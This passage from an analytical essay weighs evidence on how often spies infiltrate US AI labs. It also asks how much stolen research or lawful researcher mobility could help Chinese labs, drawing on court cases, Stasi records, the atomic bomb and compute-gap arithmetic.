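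Cases that do reach court take years to get there. A jury convicted Ding three years and eight months after his first upload. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a report for a think tank that wants tougher action against Chinese technology theft, describes how US prosecutors charged two hackers in 2018 over intrusions going back to 2006. An agent who joined an AI lab in 2025 could be caught and convicted but not appear in the conviction figures until the end of the decade.

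Convictions are probably also a skewed sample. Tromblay distinguishes between employees who take files to a new job, those who stay and keep passing material on, and those who let other people in. Someone about to leave tends to copy a lot in a short time and then turns up at a competitor, where a former colleague may notice. An agent who stays for ten years can take very little at a time, and some algorithmic secrets are short enough to memorise. Even with a good estimate of how often companies catch departing thieves, we would therefore know little about how often they catch spies who stay.

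The number of detected cases can fall while the activity continues, and this may have happened with hacking. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would support hacking for commercial gain. According to Tromblay, the security firm FireEye saw network break-ins by groups with Chinese state backing drop from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become stealthier. In 2021 US prosecutors charged people linked to China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, with a hacking campaign that had allegedly run from 2011 to 2018, through the apparent lull. Hacking may also have decreased, but FireEye's numbers alone aren't enough to tell.

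The number of prosecutions also depends on how hard the government looks. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments ran together, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people who spoke to The New York Times for an investigation published on 2 December 2026 and summarised in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). A White House official responded that the administration had taken other enforcement and counterintelligence measures, and the Justice Department had announced a new task force on AI in November. If prosecutions fall in the next few years, possible explanations will include both the end of the strike force and a fall in spying.

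### Approaches to employees

The Times based its investigation on court records and more than twenty interviews with former law enforcement officials, company employees and security experts. Its most detailed story came from an engineer in Google's AI division, who spoke anonymously. A woman approached him in 2026 at a gym in New York, said she came from a small Californian town near the one he grew up in, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

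This is good evidence that the meeting happened and that Google took it seriously. It doesn't establish who she worked for, if anyone. The Times found that Russia, Persian Gulf states and rival companies also target AI firms, so even if she was a spy, she might not have been working for China.

A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to obtain secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. Without a starting figure, this could mean an increase from three to six or from 300 to 600. Some of the rise may also come from increased reporting, since staff are more likely to report an odd conversation if they have just read security advice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave their staff such advice in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars.

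The estimate counts suspected attempts, and those that reach a security team are mostly failures, because an employee who accepts an approach and starts handing over files doesn't report it. A hundred approaches would produce one agent at a 1% success rate and ten at 10%, but nobody has published the actual rate. Still, it would be surprising if a government that kept trying never succeeded. Anthropic evidently worries about this as well as about fake applicants. According to Constantin, the company warned in its share-sale filing that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

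### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

The most prominent alleged approach involved Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that train frontier models. In November 2026 he admitted to an extramarital affair, amid allegations of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, Alice Huang, an executive at the data-centre company Megaspeed. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026), reported on 6 November that she was a spy for the Ministry of State Security. A day earlier, three House committee chairmen had called her a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, but that wording relies on the press, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

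China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", according to IANS. Jensen Huang told House committee leaders in a written statement on 1 December that he did not believe she was a spy. Both statements are weak evidence, because the ministry would presumably have said the same if the allegation were true, and a competent spy would have hidden it from Huang. But the public case against her rests largely on what officials have told reporters, which outsiders cannot check.

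Nvidia's board, citing input from the US government, said that Jensen Huang's return as chief executive posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). A Justice Department official said in December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Neither statement covers what Alice Huang was doing.

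Even if everything alleged about her is true, the number of known agents on the staff of AI labs would not change, because she worked for a different company and her alleged target ran a chip designer. Someone close to Nvidia's chief executive might hear about future chips, large customers and export plans, all of which a foreign government would want to know, but would be much less likely to hear how OpenAI trains its models.

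The affair is more useful as evidence about secrecy. Dorfman and Cadell, citing the Times, write that President Trump kept information about the relationship to himself for a year because he feared damaging Nvidia. If so, a suspected case could reach the president and still be missing from any public count. Isackson (2026), in *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble*, is more suspicious of the whole story, arguing that deception is so common in business, intelligence and the media that ordinary readers can hardly separate fact from fiction. That is a fair reason to be less confident in the story, but he offers no evidence that it is false.

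### Numbers from the defence industry

The closest thing to regular statistics comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency that oversees companies and universities cleared for classified work. Those organisations send it reports of suspicious contacts, such as a stranger asking for technical details. According to IANS, the agency identified about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, suspicious-contact reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000.

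Incidents rose by about 7 percent while reports fell by about 30 percent. Foreign spies may have become more active, but contractors may also have stopped reporting so many harmless contacts, or the agency may have sorted them differently. The counts clearly depend on definitions. Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* quotes an agency official named Redding as saying that 30,000 suspicious contacts a year yield 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, which is well above the published number of incidents. He also said that the FBI opens an espionage case every twelve hours on average. That is about 730 a year, but the FBI opens a case to find out whether a suspicion is right.

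The breakdown by method is more relevant to AI companies. In January 2026, DCSA (2026) reported that résumés were the most common method, at 28 percent of attempts, compared with 21 percent for paid consultations and other approaches to experts. A spy who sends in a résumé may want a job inside the company, as Anthropic says its fake applicants did. But the agency counts applications, which companies may have rejected. It attributed 43 percent of incidents to East Asia and the Pacific, a region that contains China, North Korea and several American allies. These percentages leave out honest applicants from the same places, so they can't show how likely any particular applicant is to be a spy.

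Even in this sector, the government sees only part of what goes on. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2026 that the agency carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections of contractor facilities. Most research at AI companies is unclassified and falls outside those inspections.

Tromblay also cites a 2019 New York Times report that 600 recruits of Thousand Talents, one of China's talent programmes, worked for US companies. Some participants in the programme tried to steal trade secrets, but taking part was not in itself theft, and the 600 worked in many industries. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of insiders at AI labs.

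### How far to trust the warnings

Four former officials discussed the threat to AI labs before the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports no estimate from any of them of how many insiders there are. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said the fight against terrorism after the attacks of September 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies. Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official, thought many individual states were poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying.

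Their testimony supports the narrower points that China has a strong motive and that American counterintelligence is weak. If McMaster is right, the 2 percent column in the table may be more realistic than the 25 percent one. That makes a larger number of undetected agents possible, but it doesn't make any particular number likely. Witnesses at a House hearing on China in June were more divided. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad measures aimed at China.

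Serving officials may well know more than they can say, since publishing a case can expose an informant or warn a suspect. Military investigators say they help firms guard against spies, but some executives complain about this secrecy and say the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). Secret evidence could therefore justify more alarm than the public evidence does, or less, and the public has no way of finding out which.

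Other people who give warnings have a financial interest in the threat. In 2025 The Times of London reported that China and Russia were using women who posed as investors, researchers or romantic partners to target American technology workers. One source, James Mulvenon, said he had been targeted himself. Ynet's *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* notes that he works for Pamir Consulting, which sells risk assessments to companies investing in China. The head of Strider, another security business, has compared the targeting of big technology companies to the targeting of countries. Both men may be right, and they may see cases through their work that other people don't. But security companies have a commercial reason to emphasize the threat, and politicians have a similar incentive.

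No sceptic seems to have published any estimate. The nearest thing is an argument about motive from Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, he told a congressional commission in April that China's reasons for stealing American AI were "mixed" and had been limited until recently, because Chinese developers were competing to spread cheap models that were good enough for most uses and Beijing was wary of depending on foreign technology. He thought this was changing because the best models had become useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos was not then open to outsiders for testing, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. If he is right, there may be few long-established agents in the labs but a growing number of recent ones, who would not yet appear in any conviction figures.

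The closest public claim to an estimate of the number of undetected insiders is Jacob Coxon's 90 percent confidence that OpenAI and Anthropic both have Chinese spies. If agents were scattered at random, an average of only three per company would make it about 90 percent likely that both companies had at least one. If each agent had a 10 percent chance of being caught each year, three agents would all go undetected for three years 39 percent of the time. Coxon's claim is therefore easy to reconcile with the lack of convictions. Whether so few people could help a Chinese lab much depends on what they can access and what the lab can do with it.

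## Could a Chinese lab use research that an insider carried out?

Stolen research helps a Chinese lab only if its engineers can understand it and make it work on their own machines, and the lab can afford to train a model with it. These conditions matter mainly for stolen methods, because a lab with finished model weights can simply run them.

### Why documents are often not enough

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the best-known account of the problem in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know about the subject. A firm's own research therefore produces new results and also helps it follow what others are doing. A firm that neglects a field for too long may not notice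 important developments in it.

Some knowledge is also missing from the documents. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited laboratories that were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser, and he described them in *The TEA Set* (1974). No laboratory had succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some laboratories with such contact still failed. Some of the missing details were trivial. For example, the wire from a capacitor to an electrode had to be very short, but builders didn't write this down because they didn't know it mattered. Knowledge that people gain by doing the work and that documents don't fully convey is called tacit knowledge.

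Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found the same thing when they interviewed nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers had powerful computer programs but still relied on judgement that took years to learn from older colleagues and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapons, even if it had the files.

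### What East Germany gained from its spies

The best measurements of how industrial espionage affects the recipient come from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the records of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, which ran informants in West German companies and universities. The Stasi's database of scientific and technical intelligence survived the collapse of East Germany by luck.

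In a working paper with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) counted 189,725 items in the database, from 2,968 informants. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, so the two economists could assign most of the items to one or more of 16 industries. About 100,000 items concerned computers, electronics and office machines. For each industry, they compared the flow of stolen information with changes in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

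A simple comparison could mislead in two ways. If West German firms in an industry were inventing a lot, there would be more to steal, but those firms would also be pulling further ahead, which would make spying look useless. The Stasi might also have concentrated on industries that the East German government already expected to catch up or fall behind. To reduce these problems, Glitz and Meyersson measured how the productivity gap in each industry changed in the three years after the information arrived. They also allowed for patent applications, the initial size of the gap and events that affected all industries in a given period.

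They also looked for changes in the flow of information that the Stasi had not planned. In one test they used only the flow they would expect from informants already in place in 1970, whose jobs couldn't reflect what the Stasi wanted ten years later. In another they used the loss of productive informants, who often stopped reporting, for example, because they retired or changed jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the basic comparison, but the differences could have been due to chance. They also repeated the analysis for 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the stolen information, and found no comparable effect.

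In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was 35 percent as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 30 percent as productive without the spying. The working paper's estimate was less than half as large, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. According to a summary by the US think tank ITIF (2022), the published version also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in information, which is large but not extreme, narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points.

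Industrial espionage slowed East Germany's fall behind West Germany in computers and electronics, the fastest-moving field and the one its spies targeted most heavily, but didn't stop it. West German productivity in the industry rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson calculated in 2017 that it would have reached about 6.6 times without the spying.

Most of the benefit came from very few documents. The Stasi graded some of the items it received and gave only 2.8 percent of those its top mark. These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while items marked "average" or "valuable" had no detectable effect. Espionage also worked best where East Germany's productivity was already close to the West's. The estimated effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the largest, where it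 was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory, because engineers near the frontier could make more use of what they received.

Spying also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" and saying it was no strategy for becoming a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis thinks the programme ultimately failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, and that copying stopped working when East Germany tried to make an advanced memory chip. The Stasi did deliver material for that project. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit chip in November 1986, and an informant supplied the technology almost two years later, in September 1988.

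Unlike East German state companies, Chinese AI labs compete with one another and can read a huge public literature and study other companies' open-weight models. An unpublished method helps them only if it is better than what they can learn from those sources. But their engineers are much closer to the frontier than East Germany's computer engineers were, so each good secret should be more useful to them.

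A victim's losses may be a poor measure of what the thief gains. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known incidents with American victims from 1995 to 2024, with China as the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. Revenue and research spending at the targeted companies fell by roughly 40 percent within five years, but did not fall this way when the attempted theft failed. Yet they found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share in the affected industries. Their evidence on trade is weaker than that on companies, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spies had failed. A lab could still gain from secrets in ways that don't appear in exports.

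### How much time the atomic spies saved

The atomic bomb, Ben Horowitz's favourite example of leaked secrets, is also the best-known case of a competent team receiving a nearly complete design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium weapon. Soviet designers copied the weapon closely and tested their version in August 1949.

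In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that Fuchs and other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence sped up the programme by two or three years. Both estimates are judgements about what would have happened without spying, but they are fairly close to each other.

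Even with the design, the Soviet crash programme took four years, longer than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had to find and mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and no document could supply any of those. Its physicists also spent time checking the stolen information, because they could not be sure it was right. They could clearly have designed a bomb themselves, since in 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy. The spies therefore saved time for people who would have succeeded anyway, and the shortage of material limited how much. A shortage of compute may similarly limit how much time stolen research can save an AI lab.

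Soviet industry often did worse with civilian technology. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), Soviet factories had trouble integrating stolen technology, and many acquisitions led to technical dead ends.

### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

The closest modern comparison is an alleged transfer from South Korea's Samsung to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of memory chips. Samsung spent about 1.6 trillion won, over $1 billion, on a process for making 18-nanometre DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Making such a chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers record the order, machines and settings in a document called a process recipe plan.

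South Korean prosecutors say CXMT had a written plan to acquire Samsung's DRAM recipe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, the alleged plan was to obtain the recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October and start producing 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. CXMT had first tried to rely on what its engineers remembered.

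The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Jeon, a former Samsung manager who moved to CXMT to work on equipment spending. *"100% Samsung's"* (Chae, 2026), a Korean-language article, summarises his testimony and the investigation. Jeon said that CXMT's first recipe was poor. According to investigators, an engineer named Park then copied information about Samsung's process by hand onto twelve notebook pages before leaving Samsung. After he joined CXMT, its engineers quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards. In 2018 CXMT ordered all the equipment for a production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won. Jeon told the court that nobody would take that risk without a proven recipe, and that he was "100 percent" certain the recipe was Samsung's.

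His certainty was partly an inference from CXMT's spending. He also had a reason to cooperate. He denied everything at his first trial, and the court sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2026 (Reuters, *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026). He confessed during his appeal, and in October the appeal court reduced the sentence to five years (Lee, *Ex-Samsung Man Accused of CXMT Leak Gets Five Years on Appeal*, 2026, also in Korean).

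Prosecutors indicted Jeon and nine others in 2025. They had already charged Kim, a former Samsung department head who ran CXMT's first development team. Investigators cited by DIGITIMES said Kim obtained the data with help from people inside Samsung. Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) reported that an appeal court gave him six years, taking his cooperation into account. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent his case back because the lower courts had treated separate offences as one. The High Court then ruled against him again and fined him 200 million won, the Miami Herald reported. Park is in hiding in China and has not stood trial. Most of the other defendants deny knowing that the recipe was stolen and argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their own experience and memory.

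If the courts and Jeon are right, a Chinese company made productive use of a stolen process. That is more than prosecutors have shown in any case involving a US AI company. Twelve handwritten pages made a large difference because CXMT had also hired people who understood them, offering at least twice their old salaries. States and companies have long looked for people as well as documents. Glitz and Meyersson mention American industrial spies who searched Britain around 1800 for new machines and skilled workers to run them.

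Yet CXMT did not mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, seven years after Park allegedly copied the notes and five years after the date in the alleged plan. Chip factories take years to build and adjust. An AI method is software, so a lab should be able to use it much sooner, though not immediately.

### What a lab must do with a stolen method

Suppose an employee of a US company tells a Chinese lab about an unpublished change to pretraining that cuts the compute needed by two-thirds. The lab must first decide whether to believe it. The change may work only when combined with other changes. The employee may have misunderstood the method, or may have heard about it before it failed the company's own tests. A team that has worked on the same problem can often tell within a day whether an idea is plausible, but an intelligence service probably can't.

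An intelligence service can also be slow. In the database's last years, items that Stasi staff didn't grade on the day of arrival waited an average of 124 days for a grade. That is about the same as the four-month lag Mozilla reported between private and downloadable models. A secret about AI can lose much of its value while somebody looks for the right reader, although a modern service can send a file in seconds and an insider might deal directly with the lab.

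The lab then has to rebuild the method in its own code. Stolen code would help, because it includes the kind of detail that a laser diagram left out. But a large company's training code depends on thousands of other internal files, and its engineers write it for particular chips and network connections. Code for Google's own TPUs would need a lot of work before it ran well on Nvidia or Huawei chips. Engineers at the receiving lab might find it quicker to reimplement the method from a one-page explanation. Coding models have made this step easier for everyone.

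Engineers next train pairs of small models at several sizes, one with the new method and one without, to check whether the advantage holds, grows or disappears as the models get larger. The method may need a different learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves at every step, or a different mixture of data. Tacit knowledge matters here, because an experienced researcher will recognise a curve that looks wrong and know which setting to try first. A beginner can't learn this from a stolen note that only confirms the method works.

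Finally, the lab has to risk a full training run. A method that passed every small test can still make a large run unstable. A failed run uses up a larger share of a poorer lab's budget, so a poorer lab has a reason to test for longer.

Suppose the lab needs two weeks to judge the method, four to rebuild it, six to test it and twelve for the full run. The new model is ready after 24 weeks, or about five and a half months. If the method would otherwise have become public four months after the theft, the lab would have started the same work four months later, so the theft saves it at most four months. It saves less if the published paper would have explained the details better than the insider did, and perhaps nothing if the lab had already committed its chips to another run.

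### A stolen secret and a tenfold gap in compute

A lab's compute limits how far it can close the gap, even if its engineers do everything right. Suppose a leading company has ten times as much compute as a follower, and a secret method that makes its compute three times as efficient. Its effective compute, the amount multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, is thirty times the follower's. If the follower steals the method and uses it perfectly, the leader's advantage falls to tenfold.

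The follower has still gained a great deal, because it can now train a model that would previously have required three times as many chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that methods normally take about a year to improve that much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better methods that everyone can use. An "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while a "performance effect" lets each developer do better with the money it already spends. A company with more compute also gets the performance effect, so it stays ahead. But others catch up on tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because the leader has little left to improve.

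How much a theft matters therefore depends on what people fear. The leader's remaining tenfold advantage is reassuring if they care about who has the best model. But if they worry about how soon a Chinese lab can build a model that finds serious software flaws, the threefold improvement matters however far ahead the leader is.

The calculation assumes that the secret is equally useful to both sides and doesn't change how they divide their compute. Neither has to be true. These variations use invented numbers and start from one unit of compute in the follower's final training run and ten in the leader's:

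| Situation | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret stays secret | 30 | 1 | 30 times |
| The follower steals it and it works fully | 30 | 3 | 10 times |
| It is worth only twofold at the follower's smaller scale | 30 | 2 | 15 times |
| It works fully, but the leader has found another 1.5-fold gain | 45 | 3 | 15 times |
| It works fully, and stolen notes also let the follower triple its final run | 30 | 9 | 3.3 times |

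The last row is the strongest case for espionage, because an insider's list of failed ideas could be worth as much as the secret method. For example, the follower might spend 80 of every 100 units of compute on experiments and 20 on the final run. If the list lets it skip half of its experiments, it frees 40 units and can make the final run three times as large.

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in April 2026, examines whether copying saves labs this much in practice by comparing companies with very different amounts of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Those two still used much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Epoch AI argues that they would not need so many experiments if they could simply copy what worked elsewhere.

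This is good evidence that copying has not made research cheap for MiniMax and Zhipu. It doesn't show how much they would have spent without copying, and some of the experiments may be tests a lab has to run before it can use somebody else's idea. The two companies also can't represent all Chinese labs, since ByteDance and Alibaba have large cloud businesses and much more compute.

Epoch AI gives other reasons to doubt that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even if a lab understood a new method on the day a rival released a model, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival made further progress. Leading companies also learn from their poorer competitors by reading their papers, studying their open-weight models and hiring their researchers. Some methods, such as the transformer design behind most language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training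 runs, which favours the richer company.

Two of these arguments are weaker against espionage than against ordinary copying. An insider can pass on a method months before the release, so the thief trains its model at the same time as the inventor. Stolen secrets also go only one way, unless the inventor is spying on the thief too. The lab still faces the cost of testing and the shortage of chips, however it learned about the method.

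Anthropic makes a similar case about compute, though it sells models that compete with the Chinese ones and wants tighter controls on chip exports. Its *2028* (2026) describes Chinese labs as having "world-class talent" but too few chips, and says that better algorithms multiply compute but cannot replace it. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if the government tightened the controls. It says Chinese labs have stayed close because of their talent, gaps in the export controls and distillation. It does not list stolen research among the reasons, even though Anthropic has warned its investors about spies.

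Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a lab with little compute reaching the frontier. Four months later, Axios put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at the level of the frontier models. Either Moonshot had more compute than the smaller Chinese labs, or it gained more from efficient methods and distillation than Epoch AI expected, or both. Moonshot's success makes the tenfold gap look less decisive than it did in April, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot used a stolen method.

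### Do strong teams need only a hint?

There is a good argument that all this overstates how hard the thief's work is. The leading Chinese labs are well able to understand and apply outside research. DeepSeek, whose researchers trained largely in China, invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. Epoch AI cites both as examples of good research judgement. Researchers this capable don't need a complete set of files, and may need only to hear that a particular approach works to figure out the rest.

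Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew the general design, but not the exact architecture or training methods, produced a similar system called RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half the compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners tried harder to achieve once one had shown it was possible. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

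But the academics learned the outline from public information, as did anyone who saw OpenAI release its reasoning model. If a strong team needs only a hint, it can often get one from a product launch, and an insider helps only by providing the hint some months earlier. The better the team, the sooner it would probably have found the method without help. Soviet physicists were in this position in 1949, when they were only two years from a design of their own.

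An insider is most useful for revealing what a finished model doesn't. Outsiders can see that a new model is better at mathematics, but they can't easily see that its developer first tried and abandoned four other methods, or that a change to the data mattered more than a change to the architecture. A lab deciding between two expensive experiments could avoid running one of them by asking the right insider.

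The East German results give this view some support, because the industries closest to the frontier gained the most from spying. Glitz and Meyersson also tested whether espionage mattered less where East Germany could import more, as it should if lawful trade were a good substitute for spying, and found no clear difference. Imported machines are a poor proxy for research papers and open-weight models, though, because labs can download those and start studying them the same day.

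## How much know-how moves lawfully when researchers change jobs?

US law mostly permits a researcher who leaves OpenAI for a Chinese company to take years of experience with them. They may not take OpenAI's trade secrets, but what they know from experience is hard to separate from those secrets.

### Skill and secrets

US courts let employees use their general skill, knowledge and experience at any new employer. A company can protect only specific information that it keeps secret and that has value because competitors don't know it. A researcher who learned at OpenAI how to recognise a failing training run may use that skill anywhere, but the exact data recipe for an unreleased model still belongs to OpenAI, even if the researcher has memorised it. Linwei Ding was therefore only partly right when he told his Chinese business partner that confidentiality covers documents but not knowledge.

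A lot of valuable know-how falls between what researchers may lawfully take to a new job and what they may not. If a researcher spends six months on a method that fails, the knowledge that it failed can itself be a trade secret. But the researcher can use that knowledge at the next company by arguing against a similar experiment, without telling anyone there the reason. Good judgement about experiments consists largely of such memories, which no court can order a person to forget.

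Some employers try to keep know-how from reaching rivals with a non-compete agreement, in which the employee promises not to join a competitor for a fixed period after leaving. After a year, much of what a researcher knows about unreleased models is out of date. California has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there, so a researcher can resign and immediately join a competitor, including a Chinese one. Chinese law lets employers enforce non-competes for up to two years if they pay the former employee during that period.

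In many other states, an employer without a non-compete can still argue "inevitable disclosure", meaning that a former employee in a similar job is bound to use its secrets. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* why this argument fails in California. A state appeals court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another appeals court held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. The employer has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it.

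### What job-hopping did for Silicon Valley

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the cluster of computer companies around Boston. Massachusetts enforced these agreements, while engineers in California took what they had learned from one company to the next. Knowledge that one company had paid to develop therefore benefited others, an effect economists call a spillover. Each company lost some of its know-how but also gained from its neighbours.

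Later studies support parts of this argument. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40 percent more often than average for the industry. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law matters. But outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Michigan's legislature accidentally legalised non-competes in 1985, and Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8 percent less than inventors in comparable states.

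These two studies counted job changes but did not measure knowledge spillovers. Almeida and Kogut came closer in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They followed the careers of people with important semiconductor patents and looked at which later patents cited their work. Knowledge stayed within some regions, especially Silicon Valley, and engineers moving between local companies helped spread it. An engineer who moves to Beijing can carry the same knowledge, but loses the everyday contact with former colleagues that keeps it up to date.

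### How many researchers go to China?

The best regular data come from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, traced the careers of researchers who had papers at the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist did the same for the 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers.

| Group of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
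|---|---|---|---|
| All authors: share with a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Authors with a first degree from China: share who remained there | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Authors at US institutions: share with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree: share who had returned | 12% | No figure | 28% |

The 2022 figure for US institutions is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The conference data may overstate China's share of the best researchers, because leading American labs now publish little and Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion. The Economist also examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution.

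Most Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the country, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Pay is one likely reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

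An 87 percent stay rate and a rising share of returnees can both be right because they describe different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people with established careers in the United States, while The Economist's figure includes recent graduates from any foreign country. Younger people may be more willing to go home. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a survey in which Chinese science and engineering students in the United States were roughly split between planning to stay and planning to return. A decade earlier 87 percent had stayed, though students' plans are not directly comparable with what earlier graduates did.

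The few researchers who return to China can have a large influence. Of the ten who did in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two founded companies, two took leading AI jobs at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.

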